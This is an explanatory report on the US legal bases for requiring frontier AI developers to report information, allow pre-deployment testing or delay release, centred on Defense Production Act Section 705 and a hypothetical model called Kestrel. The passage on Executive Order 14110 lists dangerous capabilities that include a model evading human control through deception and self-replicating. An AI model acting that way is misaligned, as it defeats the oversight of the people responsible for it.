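# United States legal bases for compelling frontier AI model information and pre-deployment access

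## What a government may ask of an AI developer, and what makes the request binding

No single US statute governs how the federal government may learn about frontier AI models, test them before release or keep them off the market. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the leading American ones. Officials work with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as defense production and export control, and with presidential orders, signed agreements and plain requests.

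Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing such models would need new legislation. Eleven sections of the paper cover partial powers under the older laws, some ready for use and others far-fetched.

Officials have only partial powers, so they have to be exact about which of four things they want from a developer. The first is facts about a model. The second is pre-deployment access, meaning that a body outside the developer tests the model before release. The third is a delay in release or a restriction on who may use the model. The fourth is external classification, in which someone other than the developer assigns the model a safety level that has legal consequences. A legal power to obtain one of these seldom includes the others, although public debate often groups them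 together as "oversight" or "licensing". For example, an agency that may collect reports on a product cannot stop its sale on that ground alone.

### One model, from training to launch

Suppose a company in California is building a frontier model called Kestrel. For weeks or months, its computers adjust Kestrel's weights. These are a very large set of numbers that store what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

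The government can ask for facts at this stage, before there is anything to sell. The main federal example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It would have required Kestrel's developer to report on the training run and the security around it, who owned and held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to bring out dangerous behavior. The Commerce Department later proposed collecting these reports quarterly, with a right to ask follow-up questions.

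When developers share information matters as much as what they share. Pistillo and Stix (2024) found in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that facts about dangerous capabilities tended to come out late, often only when a model was already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, until August.

Kestrel's developer would also have to make disclosures under the law of its home state, California. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers must also keep submitting summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These requirements cover only documents and give officials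 no access to the model.

Once Kestrel is trained and working, a government may want access to the model itself, and its testers might want a version without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies that take part may also face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results, and the sensitive details the government collects could attract attackers.

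Suppose the testers dislike what they find a week before launch. If the developer agreed to a request to hold Kestrel back, it would lose time and revenue, and perhaps its choice of first customers. OpenAI received a request of this kind in June 2026, when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved partners, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened a limited preview on June 26 and told the government who was in it. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch.

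The government can also restrict access to a model after its release. On June 12, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models it had released publicly three days earlier. Anthropic could not readily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). An order covering some of Kestrel's users could therefore cause all of them to lose access.

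An outside body could classify Kestrel before a large training run, after testing, or just before launch. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on older industries for models of staged approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. Classification would reduce the developer's control more than testing does, because the outside body would not only learn what Kestrel can do but also have the final say on what the evidence means and which obligations follow. Executive Order 14409 takes a limited step toward this by having the director of the National Security Agency decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model." But that label leads to a voluntary process, and whether any present authority allows more is a separate legal question.

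### Safety levels that developers assign to themselves

For now, developers grade their own models. The best-known scale comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy set "AI Safety Levels", which paired levels of capability with the protections each would require, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. OpenAI similarly used "scorecards" to rate a model's risk before and after safeguards.

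The company that sets such a scale can also change it, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the AI Safety Levels only to describe the protections now in place. For more capable future models, Anthropic replaced fixed lists of controls with a description of the safety argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic also picks the outside experts who review its risk reports, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

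Assessing its own models is hard even for a company that takes the task seriously. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded in the same notice that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. In its policy, the company says that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the whole industry is probably governance by third parties with the power to decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

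Anthropic took the idea of levels from biosafety, where laboratories follow graded containment rules for handling dangerous microbes. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory that keeps certain pathogens or toxins must register with a federal agency and admit its inspectors. AI developers adopted graded levels without this outside inspection. Bullock and colleagues thought officials were unlikely to use the Select Agent Program itself to oversee AI.

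### What a request can rest on

Whether Kestrel's developer must comply depends on the legal instrument behind the request.

A statute is a law passed by Congress or a state legislature. It can put a duty directly on companies, as California's SB 53 does, or give officials a power to use later. For example, Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Executive Order 14110 appears to have relied on this section.

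An agency rule, or regulation, is a binding text that an agency writes under a power granted by statute. It normally covers everyone who fits its description. The agency must usually publish a draft and take public comments before the rule takes effect, and a court can strike the rule down if it goes beyond the statute. The Commerce Department's quarterly reporting schedule was one such draft. Rulemaking is slow, and Mark and Scher doubt that it can keep pace with AI.

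A subpoena is quicker, and demands documents or testimony from a named company or person. An agency can issue one only if a statute allows it, and if the recipient refuses to comply, the agency generally has to ask a judge to enforce it. A subpoena is useful for getting facts but poorly suited to delaying a launch.

A contract binds a developer because the developer agreed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not cover other frontier developers. No agency can sign on a company's behalf. The government can also attach conditions to what it buys, but these give it much less influence over developers that do not want federal business.

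An informal request has no legal force, but the request to OpenAI delayed a major release. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, attributes OpenAI's compliance to the export controls imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier, which it calls an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is an advocacy group critical of the administration, and it infers this motive from the timing. OpenAI said it cooperated because doing so offered the best route to a wider release. Both explanations can be true, since a company that has just watched a competitor lose its newest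 products has good reason to cooperate.

A binding order can also end in promises from the developer. When the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded the company's agreement to address security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

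### Why an executive order needs a power behind it

An executive order is a written directive from the President. The President runs the executive branch and can direct its officials, but Kestrel's developer is not part of that branch. An order can change what a private company must do only if a statute or the Constitution gives the President the power to do so (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service).

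The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production. The steel companies sued and won. The Supreme Court found that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed the seizure. It noted that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes.

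Courts now use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain and may depend on events and past practice. Power is weakest when the President acts against the will of Congress, because the order can then rest only on powers that belong to the President alone.

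If the President ordered reports on Kestrel under the Defense Production Act, he would claim the strongest of these positions, and the dispute would be over what the Act authorizes. An order forbidding Kestrel's release without a statute authorizing it would be, at best, in the uncertain middle position. Congress's silence sometimes helps a President. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to reserve public land, even though no statute granted that power, because Congress had gone along with at least 252 such orders. Presidents have no comparable history of controlling AI releases.

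Presidential orders that rest on the Constitution alone mostly concern the armed forces and foreign relations, and even there the president's power is limited. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to give legal effect to a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

Most orders reach a company through an agency, and a company that challenges one usually sues the officials who carry it out. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act, allows direct challenges to an agency's actions but not to the President's. It is therefore useful to identify the power the agency relied on. Executive Order 14409 names no particular statute, and its section on frontier models disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The Center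 for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction. It may be one as policy, but the disclaimer covers only what that section authorizes. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers, so the restriction's legality depends on export control law.

### Five questions for any claimed authority

When an official tells Kestrel's developer to do something, five questions bring out how much law is behind the demand.

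1. Who holds the power? A statute gives it to a particular official, who may be able to pass it on. Section 705 names the President, and a 2012 executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department. An office with no such power can only ask.

2. Whom does it reach? A law may cover every developer, only large ones, or only those that signed an agreement. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell. The government had still not published its voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 in mid-October 2026, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists the models it covers among the things left unclear.

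3. What can it demand? The answer should name one or more of the four requests: facts, access, a delay or restriction, or a safety level from outside.

4. What does refusal cost? It may mean a fine, a court order or a lost contract. For an informal request the legal cost is nil, and the developer has to guess at the rest.

5. When does it end? Most powers under the Defense Production Act lapse unless Congress renews them, and a new President can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025.

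## Requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

Before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department used it to legally require AI developers to provide information, under the authority of Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, carried out this work.

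### How Section 705 works

The section, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President take sworn testimony, inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", and require people to keep records and file reports. Each use must be, in the President's judgment, necessary or appropriate for carrying out the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and BIS relies on that provision for its surveys. The power lasts as long as the Act is in effect and for two years afterward.

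In the White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), President Obama assigned the Secretary of Commerce to analyze how well American industries could support the national defense. He also gave agency heads, including the Secretary, the President's Section 705 powers for their own tasks under the order and let them delegate those powers further, which is how BIS came to hold them. The order is still in use, and President Trump amended one of its energy provisions in March 2026 through the White House's *Executive Order No. 14391. Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*.

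The delegation is less clear about subpoenas. A clause in the 2012 order grants subpoena power for work under certain parts of the order, such as those on priority contracts and expanding production, but the instruction to analyze industries is in a different part. BIS's regulations still provide for subpoenas, and the clause introduces its list of powers with "shall include", which suggests that the list is not complete. A developer that refused to answer could ask a court to decide whether the delegation covers these subpoenas.

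BIS published its survey procedure in the Federal Register (2015). A study starts with a request from a government agency. BIS must then define the survey's scope and purpose and confirm that adequate data aren't already available from a federal or other authoritative source. The Office of Management and Budget reviews the questions, as it does other paperwork that agencies impose on the public. BIS and the requesting agency choose the recipients, who may include universities, nonprofit groups and suppliers several transactions away from the finished product.

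Each recipient gets a letter with a deadline and must answer in full. If BIS asks for specific figures, a company cannot give totals instead, and a promise of confidentiality to a customer does not excuse it from answering. BIS may exempt an organization that has no presence in the United States or no connection with the subject. It may also exempt a company less than a year old, so a new AI developer could have sought an exemption. Extensions generally last no more than two weeks, and the original deadline stands until BIS grants one.

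If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and a federal district court can enforce it and punish further refusal as contempt. Willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so contempt of court and prison are the more serious threats.

Section 705 also bars officials from publishing or disclosing information obtained from a company if the government deems it confidential or the company requests confidential treatment, unless withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. The President has delegated the authority to make that exception, and the Under Secretary for Industry and Security exercises it for BIS surveys. BIS treats every survey answer as confidential from the start. An official who willfully violates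 the ban faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

### One-time surveys and continuing reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and its predecessors had run surveys under the Act since the mid-1980s. They asked companies about topics such as employment, suppliers, research and finances to find out whether an industry could meet military and essential civilian needs. Some surveys covered industries other than arms, including one on drug ingredients. BIS told recipients that their answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding and that it wanted any forecasts only for aggregate statistics.

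In 2015 BIS described its surveys as "one-time exercises", whereas Executive Order 14110 called for information "on an ongoing basis". A one-time survey may be enough for a product that changes slowly, but an AI developer can start planning its next model soon after answering, and the survey would miss it.

BIS has to identify a company before sending it a survey, whereas a standing rule requires reports from any company that crosses a published threshold, even one BIS has never heard of. BIS must first put such a rule through public comment, but it can send surveys under its existing regulations.

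The AI reports also differed in purpose from the traditional studies, which assessed the strengths and weaknesses of a whole industry. They covered particular models and the dangers their developers had found in them. Critics later disputed whether Section 705 authorizes the government to require such reports.

### What Executive Order 14110 demanded

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of weights, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.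 A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using such abilities.

Developers had to report on three subjects. These included current and planned training, along with its physical and online protection against sophisticated attackers, and the ownership and security of the model's weights.

The third subject was red-teaming. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on such tests, and developers were to report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until the guidance existed, they had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four dangers:

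- making it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- finding flaws in software and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication, meaning that a model copies or spreads itself.

Developers also had to describe what they had done to reduce these risks.

The order required companies to report test results but gave officials no right to access the models or run their own tests. During the interim period, a company that had not tested for one of the four dangers had no result to report for it. Section 4.2 set no safety levels and attached no consequence to a bad result, so a developer could have reported alarming findings and released the model the next day without violating the section.

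Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024). However, the reporting requirement set no safety standard for companies to meet. Officials could use what they learned to press a company, but they would have needed another legal power to block a release.

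Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster is a group of connected machines that can work together on training. This duty covered individuals and companies that rented out computers without building models. A list of clusters would have shown the government where someone could train a frontier model, even if nobody had yet announced one.

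Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers that trained large models on their machines. President Biden based those rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute on foreign threats, rather than the Defense Production Act.

### How many chips, and how long a run

The order left the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters would be subject to reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, interim thresholds applied. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

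A cluster was reportable if its machines sat in one data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. For a sense of scale, take Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of the time. At the 16-bit precision common in training, its top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a reportable cluster would need:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

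That number depends on how one measures the chip's speed. An H100 runs about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. Chip makers also advertise speeds with "sparsity", a technique that doubles the figure again by skipping some calculations that involve zeros. At the highest advertised speed, about 25,000 chips would reach the threshold. The order did not specify the precision or whether sparsity counted, so owners of mid-sized clusters were unsure whether they had to report.

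Now suppose that the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model from the previous section, trains it on 100,000 H100s. At top speed the run would cross the model threshold in a million seconds, or 11.6 days:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds

Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and one another. If the cluster averages 40 percent of its top speed, Kestrel crosses the threshold after about 29 days.

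A company with 20,000 of the same chips would need about 145 days to pass 10²⁶ operations. Its model would then be covered, even though its cluster would be far too small to report on the 16-bit measure. For a biological model, 1,000 chips would cross the lower threshold in under three days, so the rule could apply to organizations much smaller than the leading AI companies.

### The survey of January 2024

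Commerce first used its existing authority to survey companies under the Act. Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to survey AI companies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The survey would ask about models trained with large amounts of computing power and about the safety tests their developers had run. BIS issued it on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline.

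Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the Act "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information". The announcement did not name any companies or give the number of surveys.

BIS disclosed slightly more about the survey in September, when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It confirmed that the survey was mandatory and had brought in information. BIS had sent the survey to companies it identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. It did not mention surveying cluster owners that trained no models, although the order covered them too.

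BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also thought that the threshold for models was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use. Because the estimate includes zero, outsiders cannot tell whether the requirement applied to any company. Confidentiality explains why BIS did not publish companies' answers, but it is a weaker reason for not publishing the number of surveys sent, which BIS knew without asking any company.

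### The proposed quarterly reports

The September proposal would have turned the survey into a regular duty. Companies that had already answered would only have had to report what had changed since. BIS also proposed to revise some of the order's technical conditions:

| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
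| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Top speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations a second | More than 10²⁰ operations a second, without sparsity |
| Connections within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No such condition |

BIS excluded sparsity from the calculation, which removed one ambiguity in counting chips, but it still did not specify a precision. The threshold would have been between 50,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision used. The faster connection requirement would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-building condition could have brought in others spread over several sites.

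Reporting would have worked in two stages. A company would first have had to email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15 if it had conducted a reportable training run or acquired a reportable cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one, with extensions available for clarifications. After its first report, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

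The detailed questions would have covered the order's three subjects and any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS also attributed this fourth topic to the order, but Section 4.2 does not list it. The addition would have let BIS ask about dangers nobody had foreseen when the order was written.

Suppose Kestrel's developer planned to start training on August 1. It would have to notify BIS by April 15, and if BIS's questions arrived on May 1, it would have to answer them by May 31. The government would know about the run and its security two months before training began.

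The test results could come much later. Suppose the developer finished training at the end of August, tested Kestrel in September and launched it on October 20. Its next notice would be due on October 15. If BIS sent its questions the following day, the developer would have until November 15 to answer, almost four weeks after the launch. BIS might have got the results sooner by following up on earlier answers, but the schedule did not guarantee that officials would see them before the launch. Pistillo and Stix had found the same problem with voluntary disclosures.

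BIS also had to explain why a law on defense production should cover AI safety tests. It pointed out that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build the most capable models and whether to encourage more development. BIS argued that unreliable models could cause accidents in military use and that attackers could disable or manipulate poorly protected ones. It wanted the results of tests for dangerous capabilities partly so that the defense industry could prepare for enemies using the same models.

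The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States, but BIS expected only large technology companies to meet the thresholds. It estimated that the work would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 of them.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to BIS's use of computing thresholds. Such thresholds are practical because a company can estimate the computing power for a run before it starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model will be able to do. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the order's much lower threshold for biological models reflects this.

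### What remained after the revocation

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes. This removed the instruction to collect continuing reports, which BIS had cited as part of the legal basis for its proposal. Section 705, the 2012 delegation and the ordinary survey rules stayed in force.

The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the proposed reporting rule among BIS rules at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Officials had clearly updated the agenda since the change of administration, because it contained more than 20 new rulemakings, including a planned replacement for President Biden's rule on exports of AI technology. They may have meant to keep the reporting rule or failed to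 remove it, but a place on the agenda has no legal force either way.

The quarterly rule never took effect, so no company ever owed a report under it. BIS had planned to add the rule to its survey regulations as section 702.7, but those regulations, *Industrial Base Surveys* in the Code of Federal Regulations, end at section 702.6.

The answers to the January 2024 survey are still confidential because their protection comes from Section 705 and did not end with the executive order. Section 705 does not require BIS to return or destroy the information it collects. The Under Secretary could release the answers only after deciding that secrecy was contrary to the interest of the national defense. Any released answers would describe models and plans that are now almost three years old.

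## Whether the reporting requirement could be imposed again

Section 705 remained law after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so an official could try to use it to require the AI reports again. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and technology lobbying groups questioned whether the section could authorize such reports. According to Bullock and colleagues, nobody had sued by July 2024. The official would have arguments on both sides to weigh, but no court decision on the reports themselves.

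Time is also short. Section 705 expires on December 11, 2026, along with most of the Defense Production Act (DPA), unless Congress renews it.

### The case for legality and the objections to it

The argument begins with the purpose of the reports, because Section 705 covers information that is "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, to enforce or administer the DPA. Some critics said the 2023 order was unlawful because AI did not present a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues reply that the section does not require one, and its text supports them.

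A better objection is that the President's discretion extends only to information that serves the DPA's own purposes. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, makes this argument. It draws on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton had issued under the Procurement Act, another broadly worded statute. On Mehra's reading, a President must show a clear "nexus", or connection, between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The case is imperfect support, since the court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law. Still, a judge would probably ask whether AI reports are connected to the DPA's purposes.

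An official defending a new reporting requirement could best rely on the sentence on industry studies that Congress added to Section 705 in 2003. The Commerce Department had already published an assessment of the US artificial intelligence sector in August 1994. A survey of which companies can build frontier models, and with what computers, would be similar to such studies. A demand for safety test results would be less similar, so the official would also have to show that those results concern national defense.

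The DPA's definition of "national defense" includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". In 1950, it covered only military and atomic energy operations. Critical infrastructure now includes "cyber-based" systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. If a model could help someone shut down a power grid, information about that ability would be relevant to protecting the grid.

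Presidents have stretched the meaning of "national defense" further in practice, using the DPA to keep meat-processing plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic and to speed up baby formula production. In October 2026 the administration said that DPA funding would increase refining output and lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes this "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Mehra argues that the meat and baby formula orders went beyond the statute because other food was available and neither shortage threatened the country's defense.

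These episodes are weak precedents for AI reporting. They relied on the DPA's powers over production, contracts and funding, and a court that had never approved those uses would have little reason to rely on them when interpreting Section 705.

The next step is to show that AI model safety falls within the definition. Bullock and colleagues note that in 2022 the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, listed "safe and/or secure AI" among technologies that could be significant to national security. Critics object that the DPA concerns production and cannot support safety rules that restrict it. Bullock and colleagues answer that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as molding or machining its parts. They cite a 2018 survey of the supply chain for the C-17, a military transport plane. The survey devoted more than ten pages to spending on physical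 and cyber security.

The C-17 survey is only partly comparable, because it covered suppliers for a military aircraft, while most frontier models are commercial products. But a more basic problem with the objection is that a duty to report does not restrict production, so a developer that files its report can go on training and selling its model. The objection would be much stronger if an official used the DPA to delay a release.

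Mehra also argues that the DPA is meant for shortages and tangible needs, that AI is not in short supply, and that the reports seemed designed to inform future regulation. These objections have some merit, because BIS's hope that test results would help the defense industry prepare for enemies' use of AI is a rather indirect link to production.

Other parts of the critique do not apply to the reporting section, Section 4.2, which dealt with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Mehra quotes the order's concerns about fraud, bias, displaced workers and labels for AI-generated content, but those passages come from its opening statements of purpose and principle. A new order could avoid this criticism by omitting the broader social concerns.

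Bullock and colleagues concede that using Section 705 so aggressively in peacetime was unusual. They quote President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting industrial data under the section in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, and in 2003 Congress expressly authorized industry studies. The DPA's statement of policy also refers to defense needs "during peacetime". Such surveys are now routine. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

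Indefinite reporting is harder to defend because past surveys were one-time exercises. The statute's wording does suit a continuing duty, since it lets the President act "by regulation" and require companies to file reports and keep records. However, Mehra says a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in unclear statutes. BIS could reply that it expected the paperwork to be light.

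Even Mehra thinks the President could lawfully require some disclosures. Courts often defer to the President on national security and foreign affairs, so they might well uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities that foreign adversaries could exploit. The order would need to have a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, address a specific threat, and use measures tied to tangible defense needs.

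Questions about how developers protect their model weights from foreign spies would come close to meeting those conditions. A one-time survey on this is the safest option for the official. Quarterly reports on training and security have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. Open-ended questions about a model's "safety and reliability", like those BIS proposed in 2024, would be the easiest to challenge in court.

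### Whether "inspection" includes testing a model

Section 705 also allows the President to inspect a company's "premises or property". Officials might cite those words as authority to test Kestrel before its release.

Some kinds of inspection fit the text easily. Officials could ask to enter the data center, count the chips and check who can access the machines that hold Kestrel's weights. They could read the training logs and the full records of the developer's own safety tests. This would let them check the developer's report.

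It is more doubtful that officials could test the model themselves. In favor of allowing it, the weights and the computers that store them are the developer's property in the ordinary sense. Congress listed property separately from "writings", so the word should add something to the power to read documents. Someone inspecting a machine might also reasonably expect to see it running.

But an inspection normally examines a thing as it is. Government testers may need a lot of computing time, help from the developer's engineers and a version of Kestrel without its usual safeguards. Section 705 does not clearly require a company to supply any of these. The tests would also have to help administer the DPA, and deciding whether a commercial product is safe to sell is not part of that.

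Treating the weights as a record would not solve the problem. The section lets a company keep its records where they are if it gives the government a certified copy or agrees to a statement of what they contain. These options suit account books but not model weights. A copy of Kestrel's weights is what its developer most needs to protect, and a written statement of their contents would be useless to a tester.

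If the developer refused to let inspectors in, the court orders described in Section 705 would be little help, because they cover only testimony and documents. Section 706 lets the President ask a court to enforce compliance with any provision of the DPA, but the court would first have to decide whether the developer had a duty to allow the test. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, could also matter. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry.

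The official therefore has a good case for reading the records and visiting the premises, and an arguable case for watching the developer run its own tests. Section 705 is a poor basis for independent government testing, so the official would do better to get the developer's consent or a new statute.

### The DPA's repeated expiry

Congress has renewed provisions of the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A six-year renewal ended on September 30, 2025, and the expiring provisions lapsed until November. Bill Sponsor's *House Bill 5371* (2025) gives November 12 as the date of the law that ended the lapse.

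That law kept the DPA in force until January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress extended the DPA to September 30, 2026, through the annual defense authorization act.

The latest extension is in H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending law. Section 2004 changes the date in the DPA's expiry clause from September 30, 2026, to December 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The House accepted that text on September 1, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). No further renewal appears to have become law by December 6.

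Another short extension would not be surprising. The House passed the stopgap 370 to 48, and the Senate passed it 90 to 6, according to APPA, a trade group for public power utilities. The new deadline falls a week before Congress is scheduled to adjourn.

Four provisions of the DPA are permanent:

- Section 104, which bars wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them;
- Section 707, which protects companies from liability for complying with orders under the DPA;
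- Section 708, on voluntary agreements between companies;
- Section 721, on reviews of foreign investment.

Section 705 is not among the sections that survive the DPA's expiry. Its text extends the power to require information for two years after the DPA ends, but the expiry clause ends Section 705 itself. The government could argue that the two-year period would be pointless if the power ended with the rest of the DPA. A company could answer that Congress listed the surviving sections by number and left this one out, and that little of the DPA would remain for the information to help administer.

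For example, suppose BIS sent Kestrel's developer a survey on December 8, due on January 7, and Congress let the DPA lapse between those dates. Section 706 preserves lawsuits over liabilities that arose before the expiry date. The developer could argue that it had no such liability because its answer was not yet due. An official would not want to start a new program with that question unsettled.

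A provision of military law, Title 10, §4818 of the U.S. Code, is a possible fallback. It gives the President an almost identical power to obtain information, and the DPA's expiry does not affect it. But the information must serve the purposes of certain chapters of Title 10, and the accompanying definition of national defense is narrower than the DPA's. The definition covers military and atomic energy programs, military aid, stockpiling and space, but does not name homeland security or critical infrastructure. The power would therefore suit questions about AI in weapons better than questions about attacks on civilians.

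### What H.R. 7688 would change

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would provide a longer renewal, extending the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. As of mid-August, it had no companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

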